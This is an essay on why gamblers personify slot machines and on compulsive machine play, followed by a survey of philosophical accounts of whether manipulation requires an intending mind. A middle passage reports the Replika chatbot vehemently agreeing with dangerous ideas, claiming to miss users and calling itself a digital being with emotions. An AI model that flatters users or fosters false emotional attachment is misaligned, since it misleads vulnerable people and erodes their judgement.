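The psychologists Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner have argued that people understand moral wrongs as involving someone who acts and someone who suffers. When people see suffering but no one who caused it, they tend to infer that someone did. On this account, the player feels harmed before she sees a hostile mind in the machine. The feeling prompts her to look for someone responsible, and she settles on the machine because it is in front of her and delivered the loss.

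In their third experiment, Kim and McGill tested whether bad prospects lead people to attribute minds to things. They expected people who felt powerless to see a thing as more humanlike when it seemed more dangerous, and people who felt powerful to do so when it seemed less dangerous. Their results supported this. Only the result for powerless people fits the idea of a search for a culprit, since powerful people saw the thing as more humanlike when it posed less of a threat. The Debrecen experiment adds weak evidence for the link, because most of the personifying remarks it reports came from the group that began with heavy losses, but one person made most of those remarks.

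Players also give the machine credit. The notes on Griffiths's study include the remark "the machine likes me", and Hahmann's definition of anthropomorphism covers players who thank a machine for wins as well as those who blame it for losses. Players' search for someone to blame can't explain this gratitude. At most, it explains why players who already personify the machine for other reasons complain about it so easily.

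If suffering prompts people to look for a culprit, a victim's sense that someone meant to hurt her is weak evidence that anyone did, because she might feel that way regardless. The same is true of an onlooker who watches a gambler lose her savings and feels sure that the machine manipulated her. There may still be a culprit, since such suspicions are sometimes correct and the machine had designers who could be to blame.

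### A human, a computer and a roulette wheel

In *Computer anthropomorphisation in a socio-economic dilemma*, Cogoni, Fiuza and colleagues (2023) found that people treat things as having minds to different degrees. They had 41 men play a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns €2 if both cooperate and €1 if both defect. If only one defects, he earns €3 and the other gets nothing. Each man played 30 rounds against what he believed was a person in another room, 30 against a computer and 30 against a roulette wheel. In fact, the same program chose the moves for all three. It answered cooperation with cooperation 67% of the time and defection with defection 90% of the time.

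The men also rated each opponent for *agency*, roughly the capacity to plan and choose, and for *experience*, the capacity to feel.

| Opponent | Agency (1 to 7) | Experience (1 to 7) | Human-likeness (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.64 | 4.12 | 6.10 |
| Computer | 3.20 | 1.24 | 2.98 |
| Roulette wheel | 1.72 | 1.23 | 2.95 |

The men placed the computer about midway between the person and the wheel in agency, but credited it with no more feeling than the wheel. When people at slot machines say "it's doing this on purpose", they attribute agency to the machine, and when they say "it doesn't like me", they attribute feeling. If gamblers share these men's views, the first remark is closer to something they might believe than the second.

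The men's choices did not match their ratings. They cooperated with the computer about as often as with the person, and about 40% more often with either than with the wheel. But when Cogoni and colleagues looked at the order of play, the gap between the computer and the wheel was significant only among men who had played with the wheel first. The researchers suggest that the men anthropomorphised the computer while playing, but gave more sober answers when they had to think about it for a questionnaire.

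A simpler explanation is that players may treat the computer much like the person, and unlike the wheel, because they think it responds to their moves, without crediting it with a mind. Suppose a player thinks the wheel cooperates with probability *p* whatever he does. Cooperating then earns him 2*p* euros on average, and defecting earns 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*. Defecting earns a euro more whatever *p* is, so he should always defect. Against an opponent that responds to his move, cooperating can earn more. With the program that Cogoni and colleagues used, cooperating earned about €1.34 a round (0.67 × 2) and defecting about €1.20 (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3).

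The distinction matters for slot machines, which resemble both the computer and the wheel. Like the wheel, they produce results that don't depend on what the player deserves or has done before. But those results come from a computer inside the cabinet, and the flashing buttons react to her touch, so she has some excuse for thinking that the machine is responding to *her*. The experiment also shows that unpredictability alone doesn't make people see a mind, since participants gave the lowest agency rating to the wheel, the one opponent everybody knows is random.

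### What fluent language adds

A chatbot does respond to what its user says, and it responds in sentences. In a 2024 study by Colombatto and Fleming that Reinecke cites, 67% of participants attributed at least some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, in the sense that there is something it is like to be ChatGPT. The study measured beliefs about experience, which the men in the prisoner's dilemma had almost entirely denied to their computer. The participants and the questions differed, so comparing the two results does not isolate the effect of language. But in another study Reinecke cites, people who read ChatGPT transcripts became more inclined to anthropomorphise it, even though the researchers had told them that a language model had generated the text.

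Reinecke and her colleagues think this happens because people treat communication as a sign of an agent from infancy. In studies of babies too young to speak, the ability to communicate often signaled agency better than physical resemblance to ordinary agents did. Until recently this rule was reliable, since almost anything that could hold a conversation was a person.

The rule seems hard to switch off even for people who know better. Monti, Grünloh and Worthington (2026) each spent about two weeks with Replika, a chatbot that its makers advertise as a companion who cares, and kept journals. All three knew that the program intended nothing by the text it produced, but they still caught themselves wondering whether there was an intention behind some of its messages. One of them put forward preposterous and dangerous ideas to see how the chatbot would react, and it agreed so vehemently that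 she briefly wondered whether it was being sarcastic. Another found the conversation unimpressive and felt it was "not real at all", yet had to stop herself from writing "she" when referring to the chatbot.

Three researchers' diaries cannot show how common such reactions are, and the chatbot they talked to in September 2023 was much less capable than those of 2026. But the diaries are useful because the writers had stated their beliefs in advance. When a gambler says that a machine hates him, we have to guess whether he means it. These researchers denied that the chatbot had any intentions and still responded to it as though it might. Monti and colleagues connect this with older experiments in which people applied social rules to computers without thinking, including people who denied that computers are anything like humans.

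Such reactions can have practical effects. Monti and colleagues cite a study of Reddit posts in which some Replika users put what they took to be the chatbot's emotional needs ahead of their own. They also cite evidence that people judge information to be more accurate and less risky when it comes with humanlike cues. A friendly voice offering information seems to lower people's guard, but a humanlike appearance does not always do so. In Kim and McGill's study, a face on a slot machine made some students warier.

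Much of the difference between a slot machine and a chatbot is in who supplies the machine's side of the relationship. A slot machine player has to invent it. In the Italian experiments, the researchers supplied it in a short paragraph, and people played longer. A chatbot writes its own side and keeps adding to it, especially if its training rewards replies that users like. Monti and colleagues received messages in which Replika said it missed them, doubted whether it was good enough, and offered to go running or share cookies. Developers have some control over this. Reinecke argues that choices such as whether a chatbot calls itself "I" affect how far people anthropomorphise it, and she doubts that a line at the bottom of the screen warning of mistakes is enough to counteract the effect.

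The player's story about a slot machine is also easier to give up, because the machine doesn't reply when she reads the pay table or remembers that the reels only display a number. When one of the researchers pointed out to Replika that it was not human, its replies confirmed this and then described it as a digital being that has emotions.

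## Loss of self at the machine and the harm that follows

Some of the heaviest slot machine players don't want company from the machine. Natasha Dow Schüll, the anthropologist who interviewed Mollie, made research visits to Las Vegas between 1992 and 2007, including an eighteen-month stay. She met most of the gamblers she interviewed at Gamblers Anonymous meetings or at a clinic where she interned. Most called themselves addicts or problem gamblers, and white women between thirty and fifty were the largest group. *Addiction by Design* does not present them as a representative sample, so their accounts show what compulsive play can be like but not how common it is.

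### The machine zone

In what gamblers call the *machine zone*, players are so absorbed that they lose awareness of time, money and themselves. One gambler, Mollie, said she played to stay in the zone and put her winnings back into the machine. The more she gambled, the better she understood her chances and the less able she was to stop.

*Digital Gambling* (Schüll, 2005) describes a gambler, Shelly, who went to play at about eight one evening and meant to leave by midnight because she had work the next day. She lost track of time until the sun was coming up. Another gambler, Julie, said that once she put a twenty-dollar bill into the machine, it lost its value and became more like a token. Sharon would rather spend two hours losing a jackpot than cash it out, because she would have to stop playing while she waited for the money. Isabella felt that she was inside the machine, among the turning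 kings and queens of video poker, while her body was outside it.

Randall, an electronics technician, described the state in two ways that are hard to reconcile. He said of the machines that "you can even erase yourself", but also that he stopped feeling his hand on the machine, which seemed "like an extension of me".

People in very different circumstances described machine gambling to Schüll in similar ways. On one day in 2002 she interviewed a young waitress who lived in a trailer park and played nickel machines, and an older businessman from a gated community who played dollar machines. She found their accounts nearly interchangeable and attributes this to the machines they had in common. That is plausible, but many of her interviewees had attended the same kinds of self-help meeting, where people learn from one another how to describe an addiction. This could also make their accounts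 more alike.

### Which boundaries give way

Some of these descriptions are figurative, and the players seem to have known it. Isabella took her image from a television show in which a villain's computer programs pull people into the screen. Patsy felt that her eyes were lining up the symbols, but she said only that it was "like" having influence over them. MIT News' *Understanding gambling addiction* quotes another gambler, who called the machine a vacuum cleaner that sucked the life out of her. None of these players appears to have been mistaken about where her body ended.

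The gamblers did not lose all awareness of themselves. One of them, Katrina, wrote to Schüll that part of her mind stayed sharp and knew what was going on, but seemed unable to do much to help.

Other reports are literal. Randall's remark about his hand describes a sensation, and it may be true in the way that an experienced driver stops noticing the steering wheel. Shelly stayed all night. The waitress spent whole paychecks and then worried that her children would have no money for school lunches. The businessman drained the family's savings and worried about getting to the mail before his wife did. The evidence is strongest that people stopped limiting their time and spending and neglected their duties to others, and weakest that they actually confused themselves with the machine.

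Randall's word "extension" suggests a more favourable reading, in which the machine enlarges the player's self instead of erasing it. Some gamblers told Schüll that they played the machine like a musical instrument. A violinist who forgets her bow while playing has not lost herself in any worrying sense, since she can do more with the bow than without it. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, an anonymous essay on Schüll's book, takes the related view that addicts use the machines to gain control, because a player places small bets and loses a little each time, whereas life away from the machine can go wrong in frightening ways. Sharon's account supports this. She said the machine was one of the few places where she was certain about anything, since she would either win or lose and could then continue.

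This reading describes how play can feel, but it fits less well with what the players did. A tool that extends a person usually helps her with something she still wants after she puts it down. The same essay retells how Sharon spent four days at a casino trying to lose all her money, went home to sleep and found three nickels in her bedroom. Not having spent them bothered her so much that she drove back to lose them. She could decide when to press each button, but apparently not when to stop. Randall's two descriptions may both be accurate, since a player can feel that the machine is part of her while she loses track of most other things that matter to her.

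### Measuring absorption

Psychologists have tried to measure this state with questionnaires. Dixon, Stange and colleagues (2017) call it *dark flow* in *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play*. *Flow* is the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's term for complete absorption in an activity, and people usually regard it as good. "Dark" refers to consequences such as mounting losses and to the use of the state as an escape.

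Dixon and colleagues recruited frequent players in the lobby of an Ontario casino and analysed results from 136 of them. Each played 250 one-line spins and 250 twenty-line spins on a realistic simulator, always at 20 cents a spin. After each game, they rated how far five statements applied to them, including "I lost track of time" and "I forgot everything around me".

Players with more severe gambling problems reported more dark flow, with a correlation of 0.57 in the twenty-line game and 0.49 in the one-line game. Dark flow in the twenty-line game also correlated with symptoms of depression over the previous week, at 0.51. Dixon and colleagues suggest that the machine's frequent but unpredictable rewards distract some depressed people from brooding on their troubles. Some problem gamblers had told the researchers that playing slots was the only time they weren't thinking about the sadness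 in their lives.

A later study from the same laboratory found much weaker relationships. In *Contrasting Mind-Wandering, (Dark) Flow, and Affect During Multiline and Single-Line Slot Machine Play* (2021), Kruger, Dixon and colleagues tested 110 casino players and found correlations of only 0.20 and 0.25 between flow and gambling problems, and no relationship between flow and depression (−0.02 in the twenty-line game).

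Kruger and colleagues interrupted play every 50 spins to ask what each person was thinking about, and they suspect that this disrupted the state they wanted to measure. But flow and depression had a correlation of 0.46 in an earlier experiment they describe, which also used interruptions, so the interruptions are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The samples may also matter, because a correlation is harder to detect when people differ less. Only 13 of the 110 players scored as problem gamblers, compared with 39 of the 136 in the 2017 study, and most of the 110 had normal scores for depression. After the researchers allowed for depression, everyday attentiveness and proneness to boredom, dark flow accounted for only a further 3.2% of the variation in the severity of gambling problems, although it features heavily in addicts' own accounts.

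Other gambling researchers use the term *dissociation*, meaning detachment from one's surroundings or sense of self, or simply *immersion*. In *Short-term cognitive impacts of electronic gaming machines*, Gainsbury and Philander (2022) had 246 people in Australia play for 20 minutes on either an ordinary machine or one with a skill-based bonus game, then answer 31 questions about immersion, including some about dissociation from the real world. On both machines, people who felt more immersed were more eager to play again. However, nobody played for money, and Gainsbury and Philander note that earlier research is mixed on whether immersed gamblers are escaping bad feelings or just concentrating on the results.

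These questionnaires measure absorption better than they measure loss of self, because someone happily absorbed in a novel could agree with many of the same statements. The claim that some players lose their sense of where they end and the machine begins still depends on interviews like Schüll's.

### How much harm, and to whom

*Gambling disorder* is the psychiatric diagnosis for gambling that a person cannot control and continues despite the damage it does. *Online gambling as a public health and regulatory challenge* cites estimates that about 80 million adults worldwide have the disorder, and that 448.7 million gamble in risky ways or are harmed by gambling. *‘Out of sight, out of mind’*, a study of gamblers in Germany, cites global estimates of 72 million and 440 million. It also reports a German survey that found gambling disorder in 2.4% of adults aged 18 to 70 and in 4.9% of those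 aged 18 to 25.

These figures cover every kind of gambling and include people who never gamble, so the rate among regular players is higher. Schüll reports in her book that about 1% to 2% of the general population are pathological gamblers and another 3% to 4% have less severe problems. By some estimates, the two groups together make up 20% of regular gamblers. She adds that studies comparing forms of gambling consistently associate machines with the greatest harm.

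*Ecological Momentary Assessment of the Relationship between Positive Outcome Expectancies and Gambling Behaviour* reports that the harm from gambling is most often financial, emotional or relational, and describes the overall burden as comparable to that of depression and alcohol use disorders. Much of the harm falls on people who don't gamble. *Online gambling as a public health and regulatory challenge* reports that each gambler affects an average of six other people, through problems such as family conflict, loss of trust and domestic violence.

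*Associations Between Coping Strategies and Gambling Disorders in University Students* notes that research has linked debt to gambling-related suicide. It also cites a study of about 2,000 people with gambling disorder, whose mortality was 1.8 times that of people without the diagnosis, and 6.2 times at ages 20 to 49. Gambling need not have caused all the extra deaths. *The Reciprocal Association between Problem Gambling and Mental Health Symptoms/Substance Use* cites several reviews that found unusually high rates of depression, anxiety, and drug and alcohol dependence among problem gamblers, and these conditions can also shorten lives.

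### Do the machines cause it?

People already in trouble may choose the machines as an escape, so high rates of harm among players don't show that the machines caused it. Mollie took medication for an anxiety disorder, and while driving she would find herself on a different road with no memory of getting there. She may therefore have been prone to this kind of absorption wherever she was, although years of play could also have made her that way. The correlation between dark flow and depression is ambiguous in the same way, since depression may lead people to gamble and gambling debts can also make people depressed.

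The American Gaming Association, the casino industry's lobby, stated in 2010 that gamblers' problems lie "within the individuals" and not in the products. That same year, an Australian federal commission attributed these problems as much to the technology, its accessibility and the conduct of venues as to the players' traits.

*Addiction by Design* cites a 2002 study whose result is hard to explain on the industry's view. Regular players of video gambling machines became addicted in about one year, compared with three and a half years for other gamblers, even if they had regularly gambled in other ways without problems. If a fixed weakness in the person fully explained addiction, these people should have had problems earlier. But people's lives change, and someone who takes up machines after a divorce may be more vulnerable than she was when she played cards.

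A better test is to look at a whole country that takes away its machines, as Norway did in 2007, because players lose access whether or not they want to. A fall in gambling problems afterwards would be good evidence that the machines had contributed to them, provided that players didn't get into similar trouble with other games and the country didn't tighten other gambling rules at the same time.

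Experiments can remove choice on a smaller scale. Kruger and colleagues started half the players on the twenty-line game and half on the one-line game. At six points during that first game, they asked whether the players were thinking about the game or about something else. Players with twenty lines were thinking about the game an average of 4.3 times out of six, compared with 3.3 for players with one line. The stake and the long-run payback were the same, so the difference probably came from the game itself. Players also reported slightly more dark flow with twenty lines than with one (1.42 compared with 1.32 on a scale from 0 to 4).

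A game's design can therefore affect how much of a player's attention the game holds. The experiment doesn't show that this leads anyone to ruin, because the players had only $20 of the researchers' money and made a fixed number of spins.

The financial harm needs less psychological explanation, because the house edge costs a player money whatever brought her to the machine. Suppose a grieving woman wants a few hours' relief and would have found it in television if there had been no machine nearby. Her grief explains why she wanted to escape, but she lost her rent money because she escaped by gambling at the machine. The machine can therefore harm people who were already seeking escape, and those who most need relief may lose the most.

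The machines probably contribute to the harm and don't just attract people who would have suffered it anyway. The evidence doesn't show how much they contribute.

### Harm without an imagined mind

Compulsive gambling does not seem to depend on seeing the machine as an opponent or a companion. The Italian experiments found that players who personify a machine sometimes stay longer, but many of the gamblers Schüll met wanted neither. Rocky said he "didn't want to have a human interface". Isabella chose machines with empty seats on both sides and played a little on the neighbouring machines to keep other people away. Sharon contrasted the machine with a "human world" in which she found nothing predictable. The machine seems to have appealed to these players partly because it lacked human qualities. The gambler who called it a vacuum cleaner had first considered calling it a lover, a friend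 or a date, and decided that it was none of those.

These players may have personified the machine without admitting it, but an imagined mind could make the harm worse for some players without being necessary for it. Diane spoke of "me and my machine", though people also say "me and my motorbike", and Lola felt a vibration between what she wanted and what happened. Such remarks may reveal a sense of companionship, which may have added to what they lost.

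Sharon is a hard case for anyone who thinks a machine can harm only players who attribute a mind to it. Towards the end she no longer looked at the cards, and just pressed the buttons quickly and watched the credit meter go up and down. An employee of a machine manufacturer told Schüll that some players in South Carolina loaded up their credits, pushed down the play button and jammed a toothpick in so that the game played by itself. Their credits would run down at the same average rate whether they thought of the machine as an enemy, a friend or a box of electronics.

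Anyone who claims that all these players unconsciously attributed a mind to the machine would need evidence other than the fact that they kept playing. Treating that fact as sufficient assumes that compulsive play requires an imagined mind, which is the point in dispute.

### Harm without an intending agent

The losses that Schüll describes set back what Feinberg calls welfare interests, and they would have been the same whatever anyone had intended. Two identical machines could come from different companies, one that wants to ruin its customers and one that has never considered the possibility. A player who loses $5,000 at either machine has lost the same rent money and has to explain the same loss at home. She may be angrier when she learns of the first company's intent, and she may have a stronger complaint against it, but the intent does not increase her loss.

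Both companies intended to build a gambling machine and make money from it. Financial harm may happen without anyone intending it, but this comparison doesn't show whether a person can become absorbed and lose control without someone wanting to hold her attention. The origin of the term "dark flow" suggests that she can. Dixon and colleagues adapted it from a study of dependence among big-wave surfers, and nobody designs waves to keep surfers in the water. Mollie's lost time on the road is a more everyday example, since a car can absorb its driver even though its makers would much prefer her to stay alert.

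The psychologist Chóliz (2023), in *Is gambling like a virus?*, compares gambling disorder to COVID-19, an illness that comes from an external agent and spreads where conditions allow. In this medical sense, an "agent" is a cause and need not intend anything. The comparison is imperfect, since gambling disorder isn't an infection and companies sell gambling, unlike viruses. But it illustrates how doctors can identify a cause of harm without asking whether it has a purpose.

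One could also doubt that these players were harmed at all, since they chose to play and got some relief from it. A review of Schüll's book on the New Zealand Mental Health Foundation's website compares the zone's calming effect to that of anti-anxiety medication. For someone who has the time and can afford it, an evening in the zone may be no worse than an evening at the cinema. Feinberg's account can accommodate this, because on his account harm depends on how a person's interests fare, not on whether she was absorbed. But relief doesn't make up for every harm. Mollie wanted to keep playing even as she described herself as trapped, and the waitress's children had not chosen anything.

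Whether anyone wronged the players is harder to settle. Wardle, Reith and colleagues (2019) argue in *Gambling and public health* that political, legislative, commercial and interpersonal actions all generate gambling harms. Unlike most floods, these harms result from the actions of many people who might have acted differently. Whether a company or a government wronged a player depends on what it owed her, what it knew and how freely she chose to play. The gamblers had duties too. The businessman who hid his losses from his wife may have wronged her, even if nobody wronged him.

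## Whether manipulation requires an intention

Slot machines can ruin players without anyone intending their ruin, but whether they can manipulate players depends on the definition of manipulation. Some philosophers say the influencer must have an aim, some say an unconscious motive is enough, and others consider only the influence itself.

### Trying to lead someone astray

In 1996 the philosopher Robert Noggle described manipulation as moving a person's psychological levers away from their ideal settings. Beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters most to the decision. Noggle defines a manipulative act as an *attempt* to make another person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of such ideals. Shakespeare's Iago does this to Othello by filling him with false beliefs and baseless suspicions.

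The philosopher Klenk explains in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that the ideals relevant to Noggle's definition are the ones the manipulator accepts. In an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father, Mike, considers too dangerous. He repeatedly tells her that her parents will be sick with fear, knowing that this will make her feel guilty, and she cancels. Barnhill regards this as manipulation. But Mike thinks Janice *should* feel guilty, so by his own standards he isn't trying to give her a faulty emotion, and Noggle's definition seems not to count what he does as manipulation. If he thought her guilt was unwarranted, the same words would count, although Janice would feel no different.

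Klenk also argues that manipulators often don't care whether their targets fall short of any ideal. He imagines a politician who has no interest in the environment but gives voters good arguments for protecting it because she has noticed that such arguments win votes. Her voters reason well and reach a sensible conclusion. Klenk still thinks she manipulates them, though a reader could reasonably call her merely insincere. His example of a cafeteria manager is more persuasive. The manager arranges the food so that pupils will choose healthier dishes, but has no wish to make them reason badly.

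A weaker requirement avoids this problem. Marcia Baron argued in 2014 that a manipulator need only intend to get the other person to do what she wants and be reckless about how. A salesman who will say whatever closes the sale meets this condition even if he never thinks about whether his customer reasons well. Baron adds that a manipulator need not be aware of this intention.

### Joan's presents

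Kate Manne uses the story of Joan to test how little awareness manipulation needs. Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who, in her opinion, pay her too little attention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Manne tells the story so that it seems plausible both that the presents are an attempt to make the relatives feel guilty and that Joan does not consciously intend this. Manne later suggests that someone can behave manipulatively even while consciously intending not to.

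Anyone who thinks manipulation requires a conscious plan can reply that Joan is merely generous in an awkward way. But requiring a conscious plan would exclude young children, whom people call manipulative even when they are too young for complicated plans, and adults who manipulate others out of habit. Such a definition would be hard to reconcile with how people use the word.

Joan's story shows at most that an intention can be unconscious, not that manipulation can occur without a mind. The presents seem manipulative because Joan's resentment explains them. If a shop had sent the same presents by mistake, the relatives might have felt just as guilty until they found out, but nobody would have manipulated them.

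Several explanations of what is *wrong* with manipulation also refer to the manipulator's mind. Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", using them if they work, whether or not they are good reasons. Massimo Renzo argues that a manipulator takes over the target's capacity to choose and uses it for the manipulator's ends. A slot machine has no ends of its own, so if a player's choices serve anyone else's ends, they serve those of the casino or the manufacturer. These accounts are a good reason to think that the worst kind of manipulation requires a manipulator with a mind, but a weaker reason to define all manipulation that way, since harmful influence could have other faults.

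### Not caring whether the target sees reasons

Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, proposes that what makes influence manipulative is something the manipulator fails to do.

His definition has two parts. A manipulator, M, acts manipulatively towards a target, S, if and only if:

1. M aims for S to do, think or feel something, by means of some method; and
2. M disregards whether that method reveals to S any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

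Mike meets both conditions. He wants Janice to stay at home, and he would make her feel guilty whether or not her guilt showed her a good reason to stay. A parent who distracts a toddler to get his coat on also meets them, and Klenk accepts this. He uses "manipulation" as a neutral term and suspects that manipulating small children is often permissible.

A slot machine and a rock both meet the second condition, since neither regards anything. Only the first condition excludes rocks, and because it requires an aim, it also excludes slot machines.

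### Looking only at the influence

Barnhill's own definition of manipulation does not mention an attempt. She defines it as directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that the person falls short of the ideals for belief, desire or emotion, in ways that are typically or probably against that person's self-interest. Allen Wood goes further and allows for "manipulation without a manipulator". He has also explored how manipulation relates to the Marxist idea of ideology, which offers a possible example. A belief that keeps workers content with low pay could serve their employers even if no employer set out to spread it.

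Noggle's more recent work supports the same conclusion. In 2025 he defined manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, which can be either a faulty mental state or *akrasia*, the failure to act on one's own better judgement. He added akrasia to cover pressure, such as nagging, which can wear people down without deceiving them. Akrasia also describes Mollie, the Las Vegas gambler who knew her chances and still couldn't stop.

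Mollie's case is a problem for another popular definition, defended by the philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, that manipulation is *hidden* influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. A player who doesn't know how a virtual reel produces near-misses is influenced in this way. But Mollie knew a good deal about what the machine was doing to her, and it still kept her playing.

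Klenk objects more generally that the hidden-influence view wrongly makes manipulation depend on the target's reaction. If a car buyer sees through a salesman's appeal to his pride, the view implies that no manipulation took place, even though the salesman did what he would have done to a more gullible customer. The same objection applies to any definition based only on effects. One could answer it by distinguishing whether someone acted manipulatively from whether someone was manipulated.

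Klenk argues in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* that a person's behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it. He holds that such an injustice need not involve anyone's intention, so technology can manipulate people even if it has no mind. The dispute is then about what injustice is. Someone who thinks that every injustice is a wrong, and that only agents can commit wrongs, will still require an agent who committed the injustice.

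### Jane and Daniel

The main objection to dropping intention is that too many things would count as manipulators. Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson, who favour an intention-free account, press the objection with two cases. In one, Jane mistakes a streak of mud for a crack. The mud has given her a false belief and so made her fall short of an ideal, but it hasn't manipulated her.

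Daniel's case, retold in an essay for Cardiff University, involves a person instead of mud. Daniel has been sober for three months and has recently left a destructive relationship built on heavy drinking. At dinner with friends, he sees a stranger who looks very like his former partner, and he suddenly wants to get drunk and relive the early excitement. Seeing the stranger's face has changed his desires without engaging his judgement, and the change is bad for him, but the stranger has done nothing to him beyond sitting in the same restaurant.

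An obvious response is to restore the intention, since neither the mud nor the stranger meant to affect anyone. Pepp and colleagues instead propose that a feature or behaviour manipulates only if it meets two conditions:

1. It tends to influence others' behaviour in ways that bypass their rational decision-making.
2. It is there partly because it tends to have that influence.

The stranger's face passes the first test, at least for Daniel, but fails the second, because the stranger would look the same if Daniel had never been born. The mud also fails the second test, because rain or a passing car put it there, and its resemblance to a crack played no part.

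The second condition requires a particular kind of explanation, and an intention is only one way to provide it. The four philosophers imagine an engineer at Instagram who builds an algorithm to suggest videos that will interest users, measuring interest by how long they watch. The algorithm ends up showing Americans of all political views far-right videos that call for insurrection. Some viewers sympathise, while others are repelled but can't look away. The engineer did not foresee this. But the algorithm shows these videos partly because they get people to watch more than they would rationally have chosen to, so it meets the second condition.

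### Why revise the concept?

Pepp and colleagues consider three ways to understand people who say that machines manipulate them. These people may be speaking loosely about the humans behind the machine. They may be speaking literally, using a concept of manipulation that doesn't require intention. Or they may not really know what they mean.

The loose reading fails for the imagined engineer, who wasn't trying to manipulate anyone. The third reading would leave people without a clear way to discuss something that seems to threaten their autonomy and well-being. The four therefore lean towards repairing the intention-free concept, partly because they want to prevent such harm and work out who is responsible for it.

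These reasons are practical, and a critic could say that a word's usefulness is no evidence that it already applies, and that the revision isn't needed to assign responsibility. Pepp and colleagues call the algorithm the manipulator but place the duty to take precautions on the company that releases it. One could reach the same conclusion by calling the company negligent, as one would a manufacturer whose lifts repeatedly failed.

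The word "bypass" also causes a problem for the repaired account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if bypassing reason means leaving it out altogether, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, then guilt trips and nagging aren't manipulation. If it means any influence that doesn't work through reasons, then dressing up for a first date is manipulation. The second condition doesn't exclude this case, because people dress up for the impression it makes.

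A baby's cry also raises a doubt about the repaired account, because it moves adults before they can deliberate, and evolution has presumably preserved it partly for that reason. Anyone who accepts the account must either call the newborn manipulative or explain why the cry gives adults a reason to act and doesn't bypass their reasoning. Such an explanation seems plausible, since a crying baby usually does need something, but it means the account can't be applied without first deciding which emotional responses are reasonable.

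### Function in place of intention

Klenk has since moved close to this position. In *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk 2024), he replaces the manipulator's aim with a *function*, which a thing can have even if nobody intended its effects. A subscription page that makes it hard to cancel has the function of keeping subscribers. A video recommender may have the function of keeping people watching. On this view, influence is manipulative if it serves such a function and the aim of revealing reasons doesn't explain the choice of method.

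He also gave up the word "careless" because it suggested that manipulators are lazy, when many plan carefully. He now calls his account the *indifference view*. A swindler may spend weeks perfecting a letter and still be indifferent to whether it gives his victim a good reason to pay.

The indifference view is broader than the repaired account, because influence can be manipulative without bypassing anyone's reasoning. On this view, the politician with the good environmental arguments is still a manipulator. A composer who writes frightening music for a film without wondering whether the audience has any reason to be afraid seems to be one too. Klenk can accept this verdict if manipulation isn't wrong in itself, but then calling someone manipulative is no longer an accusation. He acknowledges that the view needs to avoid labelling generative AI as manipulative too broadly.

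### Refusing to draw a line

Shlomo Cohen (2025) doubts that any list of necessary and sufficient conditions can capture manipulation. He treats it as a *cluster concept*, which applies more or less strongly depending on how closely a case resembles clear examples. The metaphor of operating a person like a mechanism unites these examples. The features that make the metaphor apt include an intention to influence someone in this way, getting inside her head, exploiting her psychological weaknesses, a lack of transparency, effects she doesn't want, and a departure from what one would expect in the situation. Intention counts towards manipulation, but a case can qualify without it.

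Nyholm, writing in 2022 about technology and meaning in life, reserves the word "manipulation" for cases that involve people. Nyholm holds that technologies by themselves can relate to people in "manipulation-like" ways, and that a team of humans and technology can manipulate in the full sense. This avoids attributing aims to machines but acknowledges that something about them resembles manipulation. But if the resemblance lies in the effect on the target, Nyholm and Barnhill could agree on everything a slot machine does to its player and disagree only about whether to call it manipulation.

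Sophie Gibert argues that wrongful manipulation is wrong because it infringes some other right, not because it is manipulation. If she is correct, whether a casino has wronged a player depends on whether it infringed one of the player's other rights.

### The accounts applied to the slot machine

The table applies each account to the machine itself, leaving aside the people who made it.

| Account | Does the machine manipulate? | Reason |
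|---|---|---|
| Noggle (1996) | No | It attempts nothing |
| Baron | No | It has no aim |
| Manne | No | It has no motive, even an unconscious one |
| Klenk's carelessness view | No | It has no aim |
| Susser and colleagues | Sometimes | Some of its influence is hidden |
| Barnhill | Yes, for some players | It misleads them at their expense |
| Noggle (2025) | Yes, for some players | It induces mistakes |
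| Wood | Possibly | Manipulation needs no manipulator |
| Klenk's indifference view | Yes | Its features serve to keep people playing, not to reveal reasons |
| Pepp and colleagues | Yes, for some features | The features are there partly because of their pull |
| Cohen | To some degree | It has several typical features but no intention |
| Nyholm | Only in a manipulation-like way | It could be part of a team that manipulates |

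The accounts of Noggle (1996), Baron, Manne and the early Klenk all imply that the machine does not manipulate players, because it has no mind. But they are all compatible with the designer reply, which claims that people at the company manipulate players through the machine if they have the right aim or motive.

Under Barnhill's definition, whether the machine manipulates someone depends on the player. A player who hears all the winning sounds and overestimates how often she has won has a false belief that the machine gave her. If that belief encourages her to keep losing money, her case meets the definition. The case of a tourist who knows the odds, enjoys an hour's excitement and leaves with what she meant to keep probably doesn't. Noggle's later definition gives much the same results, though it also covers someone like Mollie, who had few illusions.

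On the hidden-influence view, whether a slot machine manipulates a player depends on which feature is being considered. She can't see the table behind a virtual reel, but she can check her credit balance after a loss disguised as a win. It is hard to say whether she could "easily" become aware of the disguise, since the balance is on the screen but the fanfare draws her attention away from it.

On Cohen's account, a slot machine exploits a psychological weakness, conceals some of how it works and has effects that many players don't want. But it has no intention to manipulate, and people in a casino expect slot machines to tempt them, so it is a borderline case of manipulation. The metaphor still fits some players very well, such as the man who jammed a toothpick into the play button and had all but become part of the mechanism.

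### Where the explanation runs through people

The repaired account of Pepp and colleagues applies to individual features, so one part of a machine can count as manipulative while another doesn't. The British compensator is the part that behaves most like an agent, because it monitors results and adjusts them, but it is there to keep the payout ratio near a target. If its effect on players' reasoning was no part of why it was put there, then under this account it doesn't manipulate them, however moody it makes the machine seem.

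A fanfare for a losing spin is a better candidate. Suppose a manufacturer keeps the fanfare because players stay longer at games that have it, and they stay longer because it makes losses feel like wins. The fanfare then meets both conditions, even if the machine has no beliefs, aims or feelings. If the fanfare is merely a side effect of a rule that plays a tune whenever any line pays, and nobody kept it for its effect on players, it fails the second condition.

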